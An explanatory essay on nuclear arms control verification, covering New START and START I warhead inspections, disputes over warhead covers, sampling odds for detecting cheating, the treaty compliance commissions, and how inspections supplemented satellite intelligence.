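Only a missile's owner knows how many warheads it carries on a given day, so foreign inspectors had to check by looking at the part of the missile the owner least wanted to show. The size and shape of a re-entry vehicle give clues to how it flies and how large a warhead fits inside, and the equipment around it may include decoys meant to fool missile defences. The two governments therefore needed a procedure that revealed the number of warheads and very little else. They used such a procedure under START I from 1995, and a revised version under New START from 2011 until inspections stopped in 2020.

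### One missile, from selection to count

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the later version. Once an American team has landed in Russia and named a base with missiles in silos, Russia has one hour to restrict activity there. Its crews then cannot remove missiles, or any closed vehicle large enough to hold one, from the base. They also cannot open silo doors or start putting re-entry vehicles on missiles or taking them off. Without these restrictions, they could remove extra warheads in the hours before the team arrived.

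At the base, the team receives current data, including the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile, and only then picks one missile.

The inspectors first check that they are at the right silo. A Russian escort takes a reading from a satellite navigation receiver, which the inspectors tested and sealed near the airport. If Russia has declared the silo's position to the nearest second, the reading must match it to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south. The inspectors then stand within 50 metres of the silo and watch its upper edge from the moment the door opens. The escorts must show that no vehicle entering or leaving the area contains re-entry vehicles.

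Russia can display the front section, which carries the re-entry vehicles, while it is still in the silo, or detach it and drive it to a building. If Russia detaches it, a few inspectors get up to three minutes each to look into the silo and confirm that the whole front section has come off, and the team keeps the truck in sight on the way to the building. The inspectors search the building for other re-entry vehicles, then watch or seal the exits while Russian technicians, working out of sight, remove the missile's nose shroud and cover what is underneath.

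Each inspector may look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. The number of re-entry vehicles must equal the number Russia has declared for that missile. Afterwards the inspectors search the building again, including the space under the shroud, in case a technician has removed and hidden a re-entry vehicle.

A team could also pick a launcher that the host had declared empty. If the team found a missile inside, it could count that missile's re-entry vehicles.

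### Covers and neutron detectors

The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their surfaces and exact shapes, and could also cover the platform underneath, but the covers were not allowed to make the re-entry vehicles hard to count. The covers could be hard, soft or a combination. The host could put a single hard cover over the whole front section only if it had a separate cone for each re-entry vehicle. Inspectors could look at the covers before technicians fitted them and could measure the hard ones, so they had a good idea of what each could conceal.

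Under a cover, a decoy or other equipment might look much like a re-entry vehicle. If an escort said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could ask for proof, which the host could provide using a neutron detector. INF inspectors had used neutron measurements to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 inside a closed canister. The New START test was simpler because it only had to show whether an object gave off noticeably more neutrons than its surroundings.

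The escorts measured the background twice, at least 50 metres from the front section, and took the average. To set the threshold, they added four times the square root of that average and rounded up. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the threshold was 140 (100 + 4 × √100). They then measured the object twice from close by, usually after moving it well away from the missile or shielding the detector from the warheads. If the average was 140 or less, the object passed as non-nuclear; if it was higher, the inspectors noted it in their report. Random counts with an average of 100 typically vary by about 10, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed 140 by chance.

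Either side could supply the detector, so the other needed some assurance that nobody had tampered with it. The side that had not supplied it could examine a sample in advance and partly dismantle the sets that would be used, which then stayed under seal at the airport. The rules did not provide for testing the re-entry vehicles themselves, so inspectors counted them without checking what was inside.

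### A maximum or an exact number

Inspectors followed nearly the same steps under START I, according to the State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, an annex to that treaty. But they only had to confirm that a missile carried no more re-entry vehicles than the number attributed to its type.

Suppose a missile type has eight attributed warheads and the owner declares that one particular missile carries four. If inspectors find six, the missile passes under START I but fails under New START, which requires the count to match the declared number exactly. A count of three would also fail under New START.

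The START I rule let the host hide more than New START did. Under START I, the host could use a cover with room for only eight re-entry vehicles without showing how many were underneath, but such a cover would have been no use under New START.

### The dispute over covers

Even the START I test did not work if a cover had room for more re-entry vehicles than the attributed number. Some Russian covers were so large that American inspectors could not confirm the count. One of these, for the SS-25, which had one attributed warhead, was 2.29 metres long and up to 1.34 metres across, and the inspectors could not see how much of that space was empty. The State Department's 2005 compliance report said that several START issues had gone unresolved for years. According to The Washington Times (2010), one of them was that the United States could not determine whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's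 warhead limits.

Russia had a similar complaint about the Trident II, an American submarine missile with eight attributed warheads. The United States responded with a demonstration at its Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia in February 2005. In its *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States promised not to put more than eight re-entry vehicles on the missile while START I lasted. It also offered to let two pairs of Russian inspectors, after the usual 15-minute viewing, watch American staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. At Kings Bay this distance had been 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the configuration. A result within three centimetres of that figure would show that the cover was sitting as it had in the demonstration, presumably with no room for a ninth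 re-entry vehicle.

The solution for the SS-25 was more elaborate. In February 2006, Russia demonstrated the cover at Vypolzovo, a base for road-mobile missiles, and both sides recorded its dimensions. The U.S. Government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes the procedure for later inspections. The inspectors would measure the cover again, including a ring in its rear frame that was 87 centimetres across at its narrowest. Escorts would thread a wire cable through every part of the frame, and the inspectors would seal the ends so that nobody could take the frame apart unnoticed. The escorts would also wrap a cord around one of the frame's spokes and leave its sealed ends hanging outside the cover, so that the inspectors could see during the 15-minute viewing that this was the frame they had measured. After technicians removed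 the cover, the inspectors would check the seals.

The ring was probably too narrow to fit a second re-entry vehicle, though the statement does not give this explanation. If all the measurements were within 5 per cent of those at Vypolzovo, the inspectors would record the warhead count as "indirectly confirmed". They used the same phrase for the Trident II. In both cases, they inferred the maximum number of re-entry vehicles from the size or position of the cover.

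The American statement on the SS-25 is dated May 2007, more than 12 years after START I took effect. Other complaints also went unresolved for years. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) says that some complaints against the United States had been under discussion since 1995. They concerned inspection procedures, telemetry, submarine missile tests, bombers and other matters. The department concluded that the United States had complied with START on every point.

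The State Department's next compliance report appeared in July 2010, as the Senate was considering New START. The Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading* (2010) stressed the report's finding that Russia had complied with START "for the 15-year term of the Treaty", while The Washington Times emphasised past violations, including Russia's blocking of warhead inspections on mobile missiles. Both could be true, since a country can stay within a treaty's limits while obstructing some inspections. Gottemoeller told the Associated Press that month that the dispute over re-entry vehicle inspections was resolved, according to The Moscow Times' *Close the Verification Gap*. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the American claim to full compliance and issued its own report in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied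 With START, State Dept. Says*.

New START's negotiators tried to prevent another such argument by requiring a country to demonstrate a hard or combined cover the first time it used one and to let inspectors take measurements.

### The chance of finding an overloaded missile

Each New START inspection covered the warheads on only one missile. Suppose a country has N deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on k of them. If the other side inspects n missiles chosen at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the overloaded ones is:

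1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n missiles from N, and C(N − k, n) is the number of ways to choose n missiles without picking an overloaded one. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing every overloaded missile.

If 15 of 150 missiles are overloaded and inspectors check ten at random, the first missile they check has a 135 in 150 chance of being correctly loaded. If it is, the second has a 134 in 149 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a chance of about 34 per cent that all ten are correctly loaded, so the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is about 66 per cent.

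The table shows how this changes with the number of overloaded missiles, assuming that each carries five more warheads than declared, the same missiles stay overloaded, and inspectors choose ten missiles at random each year.

| Overloaded missiles out of 150 | Extra warheads | Chance of finding one in a year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 10 | 13% | 34% |
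| 5 | 25 | 30% | 65% |
| 15 | 75 | 66% | 96% |
| 30 | 150 | 90% | More than 99% |

The real chances were probably somewhat lower, because some of the ten yearly Type One inspections went to bomber bases and inspectors could not choose a missile on a submarine at sea. A government could also have concentrated all its overloaded missiles at one site, as it could with false database entries.

### Was ten enough?

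Senator Kit Bond, the Republican vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the sample was much too small. In *New START Treaty* (2010), a Senate speech that November, he said that ten inspections would cover only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. He added that even if inspectors found more warheads on a missile than Russia had declared, Russia could offer an excuse, and the United States still would not know whether the total was above 1,550.

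Bond also thought Russia's obstruction under START I was a bad sign. He said it had done limited damage then because satellites could still confirm the attributed warhead total, but that blocked inspections would do more harm under New START. He was right, and this became a practical problem when inspections stopped in 2020.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* argued that Bond had misunderstood the purpose of the inspections. Russia had to declare the number of warheads on every missile, and inspectors were checking those declarations, not estimating the Russian total, for which ten missiles would be too few. If Russia overloaded 10 per cent of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of finding a violation. If it overloaded 20 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

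The Federation also called Bond's percentage irrelevant because the odds are nearly the same whether inspectors choose ten sites from a hundred or from ten thousand. This is true if the same share of sites is in violation, but the percentage does matter if a government overloads a small, fixed number of missiles. With five overloaded missiles, ten inspections have about a 30 per cent chance of finding one in a force of 150, but only about a 10 per cent chance in a force of 500.

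But small violations would have gained Russia little. Putting five extra warheads on each of five missiles would have added 25 warheads, less than 2 per cent of the treaty limit. In a force of 150 missiles, Russia would have run a 30 per cent risk of discovery in the first year alone. Inspections can deter such cheating even if they are unlikely to catch it right away.

The Federation added that American satellites would detect Russia loading many warheads quickly. That seems reasonable for a hurried effort at several bases, but crews who added warheads to a few missiles during routine maintenance would have been much harder to notice.

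Supporters of the treaty also argued that cheating would make little military difference. Bond quoted the State Department's assessment that American submarines and bombers could still retaliate after "even large-scale cheating", and asked what the treaty was worth if that was so. One answer is that it gave the United States information about Russian forces. Bond accepted that monitoring would generally be better with the treaty than without it, but he thought the gain might be modest and that a simpler agreement could have provided it.

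### Warheads in storage

Bond also worried about warheads that Russia could legally keep. It could test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one and store the other five nearby. Inspectors would count one re-entry vehicle and find no violation, because New START, like START I, did not track warheads removed from their launchers, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Federation replied that Russia had more reason to worry about this than the United States did, because American submarine missiles had many empty warhead slots. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) also says that the United States could probably add more warheads to its existing missiles than Russia could.

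The treaties did not limit tactical warheads either. These are used in shorter-range weapons such as artillery shells and some cruise missiles. By some estimates, Russia has thousands of them.

Counting warheads in storage would have been harder than counting them on missiles, because a stored warhead is small and easy to move, while a deployed missile has a known launcher and a limited number of places for re-entry vehicles. Inspectors would also have needed a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy without learning its design. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency did some work on verifying the elimination of nuclear weapons in the Trilateral Initiative. The European Leadership Network's commentary recommends building on that work and establishing a baseline for the world's nuclear stockpile, which governments would need before they could verify much deeper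 cuts.

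## 1972–2022: the commissions that settled routine questions

American and Russian diplomats used START I's joint commission to work out how to measure the warhead covers of the SS-25 and Trident II missiles. Each of the main treaties had a similar body, where the two sides met privately to deal with problems that the negotiators had not foreseen or had left for later.

START I listed the missiles that each country had on static display, but the American list omitted an inert mock-up of a Poseidon submarine missile that had stood at the Washington Navy Yard's museum since 1980. Russian inspectors spotted it, and in December 1995 the State Department told the commission that the omission was inadvertent and that the next data update would include the mock-up.

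The commission also dealt with changes to equipment. In 1996 the United States found a design fault in the covers over the attachment points for weapon pylons on its B-1B bombers. The replacements would look slightly different, so the United States described them to the commission before inspectors could see them and question the change. Inspectors could record anything unusual but had no authority to decide what it meant.

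According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at the first SALT session in 1969 that a permanent joint body would probably be useful. The table compares the four commissions that followed.

| Commission | Members | Sessions | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SALT) | United States, Soviet Union | At least two a year, and on request | Proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish |
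| Special Verification Commission (INF) | United States, Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | On request | Discussions private; agreements normally public |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (START I) | The same | On request | The same |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | United States, Russia | At least two a year | The same |

All four commissions could agree on technical rules without a new Senate vote, as long as the rules did not change the basic obligations of each treaty.

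### SALT: shelters over Minuteman silos

The Standing Consultative Commission, created on 21 December 1972, also handled the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. It met in Geneva, usually alternating between the two countries' missions. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy, secretaries and as many advisers as it liked. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, called it a "silent service" at a closed hearing in September 1979. The transcript is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

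One of the Standing Consultative Commission's first tasks was to decide when a dismantled missile launcher stopped counting toward the treaty limits. The Americans wanted demanding rules, because only the Soviet Union was dismantling launchers at the time. Under the procedures of July 1974, launchers had to be dismantled so that restoring one would take substantially longer than building a new one. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, said that his side got about 80 per cent of what it had asked for. The procedures were legally binding, but they set no new limits, so the administration sent them to Congress only for information.

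The best-documented Soviet complaint concerned shelters over American missile silos. Since 1962, crews working on Minuteman silos had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973, while modernising the silos, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

The Soviet side said that the shelters amounted to deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The Americans replied that the shelters only protected against the weather. That was probably true, but satellites still could not see under them. The agreement allowed existing construction practices to continue, but the larger shelters appeared only after it had taken effect. Graybeal considered this the one legitimate complaint the Soviets had raised.

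In early 1977 the United States reduced the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviets said the shelters still obstructed verification, and the Americans said they did not need to do more. The argument resumed in November 1978 in the SALT II negotiations, where Soviet officials said the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters, and SALT II banned any silo shelter that impeded verification. The commission had partly resolved the dispute, but it was fully resolved when the United States also wanted an agreement on how to distinguish launchers.

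### The INF Treaty: a rulebook for inspectors

Article XIII of the INF Treaty required the two governments to meet in the Special Verification Commission if either asked, with no fixed timetable. The article, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), said the meetings were to resolve compliance questions and agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness".

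Its most important product was the Memorandum of Agreement of 21 December 1989, signed by Steven Steiner for the United States and Mikhail Strel'tsov for the Soviet Union. The memorandum and its six annexes contained the rules for CargoScan and the neutron detector, along with many more routine ones. The routine rules covered the radios that inspectors could carry on patrol around a missile plant, how resident inspectors would rotate and how they could visit their embassy. If an inspection was delayed by more than five days, a team already in the country had to leave unless the governments agreed otherwise.

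By then, inspectors had been working for almost 18 months, but the two sides were still agreeing on some inspection procedures.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the commission's work. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements* (1998) reported that the five governments signed seven agreements on a single day in November 1998. They amended the memorandum in December 2000 at the commission's 26th session (International Information Programs, 2000), five months before the treaty's inspections ended. The commission had met about twice a year on average, although the treaty did not require regular meetings.

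### START I: marking the training missiles

START I's commission copied much of this arrangement but set deadlines. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a government requesting a session had to list its questions, and the other had 14 days to reply. Either side could request a special session for an urgent compliance concern. The other had seven days to reply and could postpone the proposed date by no more than ten days.

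The requesting side could also propose a "visit with special right of access" to the place where it thought the suspicious activity had occurred, even if that place was not a declared site. The host could refuse or suggest something else. This was a much weaker version of the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that some American officials had considered for START.

The commission could work provisionally from the day Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty, more than three years before it took effect. This helped when the Soviet Union dissolved. In October 1992 the commission adopted the U.S. State Department's *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, which adapted its rules for five governments. The United States and any one of the other four could now hold a session and sign an agreement without the rest sending delegations to Geneva.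 An agreement still needed the consent of all five to take effect, but the absent governments had 30 days to object, and silence normally counted as consent.

In April 1993 the commission dealt with training missiles. These had to look like real missiles to be useful for training, so inspectors needed a way to tell the two apart.

The U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements* record the solution, which was to damage each trainer in an agreed way. A Trident trainer needed a hole at least 25 millimetres wide, drilled through the casing of its first-stage motor and into the inert propellant. A Minuteman II or III trainer needed a triangular notch at least ten centimetres high in one of its nozzles. An SS-25 trainer needed two holes in its launch canister and a third in the motor, directly behind one of them. An inspector could check these marks with a ruler. It would also be hard to disguise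 a real missile as a trainer, because drilling through a live motor's casing would probably ruin the motor.

The commission did not have to settle every argument. In 1996, Russia still maintained that an old American missile, the Minuteman I, was a Minuteman III because their first stages had the same dimensions. The United States put identifying decals on its 26 Minuteman I first stages and pointed out that START did not limit spare missiles of either type, so the disagreement had no practical effect.

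### New START: one launch a year

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission usually met in Geneva. Its first session, soon after the treaty took effect in 2011, was scheduled to last 12 days and cover technical issues, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US-Russian Panel Convenes to Discuss New START Implementation*.

Every year the commission had to decide how many launches the telemetry exchange would cover. The Department of Defense has published the eight decisions from 2012 to 2019, which are nearly identical. In each, the commission set the number at one launch per side. The 2014 decision is dated 28 February, when Russian forces were taking control of Crimea. Technical work could evidently continue during a political crisis, at least when neither side wanted to change anything.

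New weapons were harder to handle. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2019 that the treaty directed each side to raise concerns about new kinds of strategic arms in the commission. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, wanted some of Russia's planned weapons to count under the treaty. The United States could raise this in the commission, but Russia did not have to agree.

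### Trident tubes and B-52 bombers

The longest argument in New START's commission was about weapons that the United States said it had removed from the count. Both countries had to meet the treaty's limits by 5 February 2018. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States declared 652 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,350 warheads, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, which was exactly the limit for that total.

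The United States had reached 800 partly by converting 56 submarine launch tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers. Russia said it could not confirm that these could no longer carry nuclear weapons. If all 97 had counted, the American total would have been 897. The conversions left 66 nuclear bombers, including 46 B-52Hs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

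The United States answered that its conversions complied with the treaty and that the treaty gave Russia no veto over the method.

Russia had a reasonable case on the submarines. The Navy had disabled each tube by removing the gas generator, which pushes a missile out of the tube, and bolting on a cover. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), an analysis on an independent website, argued that the Navy could reverse these steps, even if doing so was not trivial. It concluded that the tubes should have counted as non-deployed launchers unless the United States filled them with concrete or did something similar. The treaty let Russia "confirm the results of the conversion", which the analysis interpreted to mean that Russia had to agree the method worked. The case on the bombers was weaker because the analysis had no details of that conversion and relied on a guess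 that it was reversible.

In 1974 the United States had insisted on a much stricter standard, under which restoring a dismantled Soviet launcher would take longer than building a new one. A tube with a bolted cover would almost certainly have failed that test. American senators, for their part, worried about ambiguous Russian conversions. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) shows that the annual report to the Senate had to list any Russian conversion that remained ambiguous after a demonstration in the commission.

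The military stakes were moderate. At four warheads per missile, restoring 56 submarine launch tubes could have let the US Navy deploy 224 more warheads, or about 14 per cent of New START's warhead limit. But the Navy would have needed more missiles and time to refit the submarines, and it could have added more warheads faster by loading them onto missiles already in service. The two sides never settled the dispute, and Russia was still raising it when it suspended the treaty in 2023.

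### Does quiet handling work?

Mayhew and colleagues recommend taking compliance concerns to such commissions early and, where possible, in confidence. They argue that governments tend to harden their positions once a dispute becomes public. Graybeal argued similarly in 1979 that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders decided it was a violation. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II but still considered the commission valuable.

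Several SALT cases support them. In 1973 the United States saw unfamiliar silos under construction at Soviet missile fields, which would have broken the Interim Agreement if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control centres, and American intelligence eventually agreed, so a public accusation would have been wrong.

The United States also questioned whether a Soviet air-defence radar had been tracking ballistic missiles in tests, which might have breached the ABM Treaty. Moscow denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. Private talks may have made it easier for Moscow to stop without admitting anything. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public allegations of Soviet cheating made it harder for the commission to resolve disputes during Reagan's first term, when his administration also played down the commission's role.

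But privacy was neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Press leaks preceded a special SALT session in early 1975, yet Graybeal thought the useful discussions of compliance began there. The governments resolved the CargoScan dispute within weeks of a widely reported American protest, but they argued privately over warhead covers for more than a decade.

Secrecy also delayed public answers to accusations. In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to hold back new missile submarines from sea trials until then. The State Department later said that Moscow had kept both promises. But in September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson cited intelligence documents to claim that the work had continued until October. Graybeal and CIA officials disputed much of Anderson's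 account at a secret hearing, and the public could not read their answers until November.

The commissions did best when a solution was easy to carry out, such as drilling a hole in a training missile. They could not set a limit that the negotiators had failed to agree on. In 1975 the United States complained that the new Soviet SS-19 was too large to count as a "light" missile, but Moscow had never accepted the American definition of a heavy one. The commission put the question aside, and SALT II later settled it with an agreed definition.

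A commission also could not make a government give up a weapon it wanted to keep. In 2013 the United States privately questioned Russia about a ground-launched cruise missile that Washington believed violated the INF Treaty. It accused Russia publicly in 2014 and, as Arms Control Law noted, called for a commission session in 2016. Russia denied the charge, the commission could not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

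A commission also needs both governments to attend. The New START commission was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022 to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called off the session the day before. NATO later complained that Russia had refused to hold a session within the time the treaty allowed.

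## What inspectors added to satellites and other remote intelligence

By July 1988, when the first American inspectors landed in Moscow, the United States had been photographing Soviet missile bases from space for more than 25 years. Its analysts could count silos, submarines and bombers well, but they knew much less about what was inside a shed or under a missile's nose cover. The House Intelligence Committee spent three years studying such gaps and published its findings in November 1987, as negotiators were finishing the INF Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*, the committee had "strong confidence" that the United States could monitor deployed long-range missiles, even mobile ones, but not large stocks of missiles kept away from their launchers. It wanted the administration to insist on intrusive verification in some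 cases.

### How many SS-20s?

That gap was wide for the SS-20. Moscow declared about 650 of these missiles in December 1987 and had destroyed 654 by May 1991. American agencies' estimates from before and just after the declaration ranged from 550 to 1,200. These estimates come from a February 1988 New York City Tribune article that relied largely on unnamed sources. A copy is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), the file that also contains Nitze's speech.

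| Who made the estimate | SS-20s | Compared with the 654 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 8 to 16 per cent lower |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 | 7 per cent higher |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment | 950 | 45 per cent higher |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service | 1,000–1,200 | 53 to 83 per cent higher |

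Much of the disagreement was probably about spare missiles. The Pentagon assumed at least one reload per launcher, which gave 800 to 900 missiles in the field, and added 200 to 300 in storage. The field estimate implies 400 to 450 launchers, so the Soviet declaration came to about one and a half missiles per launcher. Satellites could photograph the launchers but not the spares, which were kept indoors.

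The gap became a political problem because the Senate was about to consider the treaty. If the Defense Intelligence Agency was right, the Soviet Union was planning to keep at least 350 SS-20s. In late January 1988, according to the Tribune's sources, Carlucci asked the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower his estimate. One source said Perroots was told he could be blamed for endangering ratification. He refused, saying he had no new intelligence that cast doubt on his figure. No one confirmed this account on the record, but the range of estimates became public within days. Helms used it to accuse Moscow of hiding between 165 and 300 SS-20s. Caspar Weinberger, who had recently stepped down as defense secretary, told Helms he did not know whether the Soviets had 200 more missiles.

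The inspectors could not fully settle whether the Soviet Union had hidden SS-20 missiles, because they would have missed any undeclared missile kept away from the declared sites. No public evidence of a hidden SS-20 force has since appeared, so the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was probably far too high. The CIA's 1987 estimate was too low. Moscow declared 50 to 100 missiles that the CIA had missed, which is some evidence of honesty, although Soviet officials could not be sure what the CIA had counted.

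The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* that American reconnaissance could not provide absolute certainty. Estimates based on it had understated how fast the Soviet Union deployed some weapons and overstated how fast it deployed others.

### Seeing inside, and narrowing the estimates

The number of warheads on a missile was even harder to establish from a distance. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that all its deployed SS-N-18 submarine-launched missiles carried only three re-entry vehicles each. The director of central intelligence acknowledged that his analysts could not tell whether this was true. Flight tests could not settle the question, so checking the declaration required looking under the missile's nose cover.

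The same was true of missiles in canisters, which inspectors checked with neutron detectors and CargoScan. Even with a canister open, inspectors could not always easily tell an SS-25 from an SS-20. Lajoie said his inspectors at Votkinsk had trouble seeing past the third stage, so the United States was negotiating for an optical instrument that could reach inside and measure the second stage.

Inspections also let analysts check their estimates. If an analyst has worked out a missile's length from photographs and an inspector then measures it, the analyst learns how far to trust the method on other missiles. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher (2026), in *Nukes Without Limits*, that New START inspections had helped American intelligence understand how Russia organised its forces. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the New START negotiations, said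 that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a range, and cautious commanders "probably ask for more stuff". In the case of the SS-20, a commander who planned against the highest of the main estimates would have prepared for almost twice as many missiles as the Soviet Union declared.

Some of this information would have been available in other ways, but The Washington Times reported in November 2010 that without a treaty, the intelligence agencies would have to point more satellites at Russia, leaving fewer to watch Iraq and Afghanistan for the military. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted the article in a speech supporting New START that December.

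It is much harder to show that inspections deterred cheating, because a government that was never tempted would leave the same record as one that feared being caught. The sampling arithmetic for warhead inspections is a reason to expect some deterrence. But Lajoie admitted that a smuggled SS-20 at Votkinsk "may not be the most likely cheating scenario", because Votkinsk was the only place in the Soviet Union with 30 Americans permanently outside. Any cheating would probably have moved elsewhere, where it would have cost more.

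Regular contact between officers gave later negotiators practical experience, a benefit that is easier to trace. When Feinstein visited the New START talks in Geneva in November 2009, both delegations included former inspectors and officers who had operated the weapons. The Americans who wrote the rules for Type One inspections had years of inspection experience and knew, for example, what a host could reasonably cover and how long it took to look inside a building.

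There is less public evidence of what Soviet and Russian inspectors learned. In Long's view, their intelligence services had benefited in the same way, but they probably started with better information, because the United States published more about its forces. In May 2010 the Pentagon announced that it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile, while Feinstein had to rely on a private organisation's estimate for Russia's. Russia still could not learn from a national total how many warheads were on a particular Trident missile, or whether the Navy had really disabled a launch tube, so its inspectors had to check on site.

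### What the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed each of these treaties with access to secret material. According to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989), the committee devoted 48 of its 206 meetings and hearings in 1987 and 1988 to the INF Treaty. Its public report, *The INF Treaty monitoring and verification capabilities* (U.S. Senate, 1988), was nine pages long.

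The committee's chairman, David Boren, and its senior Republican, William Cohen, left a closed meeting unhappy with the administration's assurances about an inspection dispute. They said they would ask to delay the Senate vote, the Los Angeles Times reported in *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Senators then worked with officials to draft the American negotiating statement on inspections. The committee also got the administration to agree to fund better remote intelligence collection, so it evidently did not expect inspectors to replace satellites.

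The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's findings on START I were more detailed. Its *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) summarises a secret report of more than 160 pages.

| What American intelligence had to monitor | Confidence in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles in silos and submarines, and heavy bombers | "Virtual certainty" |
| Deployed mobile ICBMs | Adequate |
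| Destruction or conversion of ICBMs, submarine launchers and bombers | High |
| Warheads attributed to each missile type | High, largely because of telemetry |
| Warheads actually on a deployed missile | Not reliable from intelligence alone |
| Mobile ICBMs that were not deployed | "Questionable" |
| Range and arming of cruise missiles on bombers | Relatively low |

Satellites did most of the monitoring for the first two rows. The committee thought that ten inspections a year would help analysts judge over time whether missiles, at least those in silos, were carrying too many warheads.

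Inspections helped much less with spare mobile missiles, partly because the United States gave up its demand to station monitors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, where they could have accounted for every motor. The Soviets had resisted the demand, and American negotiators dropped it in return for concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. The director of central intelligence told senators that "we can neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles. He judged that the Soviet Union had not stored several hundred or more undeclared missiles, but he could not rule out a smaller number.

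The Joint Chiefs of Staff were responsible for judging whether a smaller number mattered. They said that the likely forms of cheating would have little military significance but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee was right to object, because nobody can say whether a treaty meets the standard of effective verification without deciding what is significant.

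The committee was still confident in START I overall, mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed. It said the same monitoring gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective. Its verdict therefore depended partly on Russia's weakness in 1992, and a later government could not assume that the verdict still held.

Eighteen years later, the committee's leaders disagreed about New START. Feinstein's committee received the intelligence agencies' joint estimate in June 2010 and sent the agencies more than 70 written questions. She concluded that monitoring would be adequate and said that no senior intelligence official at the July hearing had questioned the estimate. Bond, her vice chairman, thought the sample of warhead inspections was much too small. Robert Joseph, a former State Department official, told another committee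 that the verification rules left "significant gaps", according to The Washington Times. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that START I's rules had been good enough only because hidden missiles would make little difference under a limit of 6,000 warheads, and that a treaty with a much lower limit therefore needed rules at least as thorough.

Feinstein also overstated her case when she told senators that there would be "no monitoring" if they rejected the treaty. Satellites would have kept working, as she acknowledged elsewhere in the speech. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said more carefully that from an intelligence point of view, "we're better off with it". Bond largely accepted that too.

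### The SS-23s in East Germany

In early March 1990, it emerged that East Germany had secretly been holding 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, missiles with a range of about 550 miles that the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had destroyed the last of its 239 declared SS-23s four months earlier. American inspectors had visited Soviet missile sites in East Germany, but East Germany's SS-23s were not listed, and the inspectors had no right to look for them. The Los Angeles Times credited neither inspectors nor satellites with the discovery.

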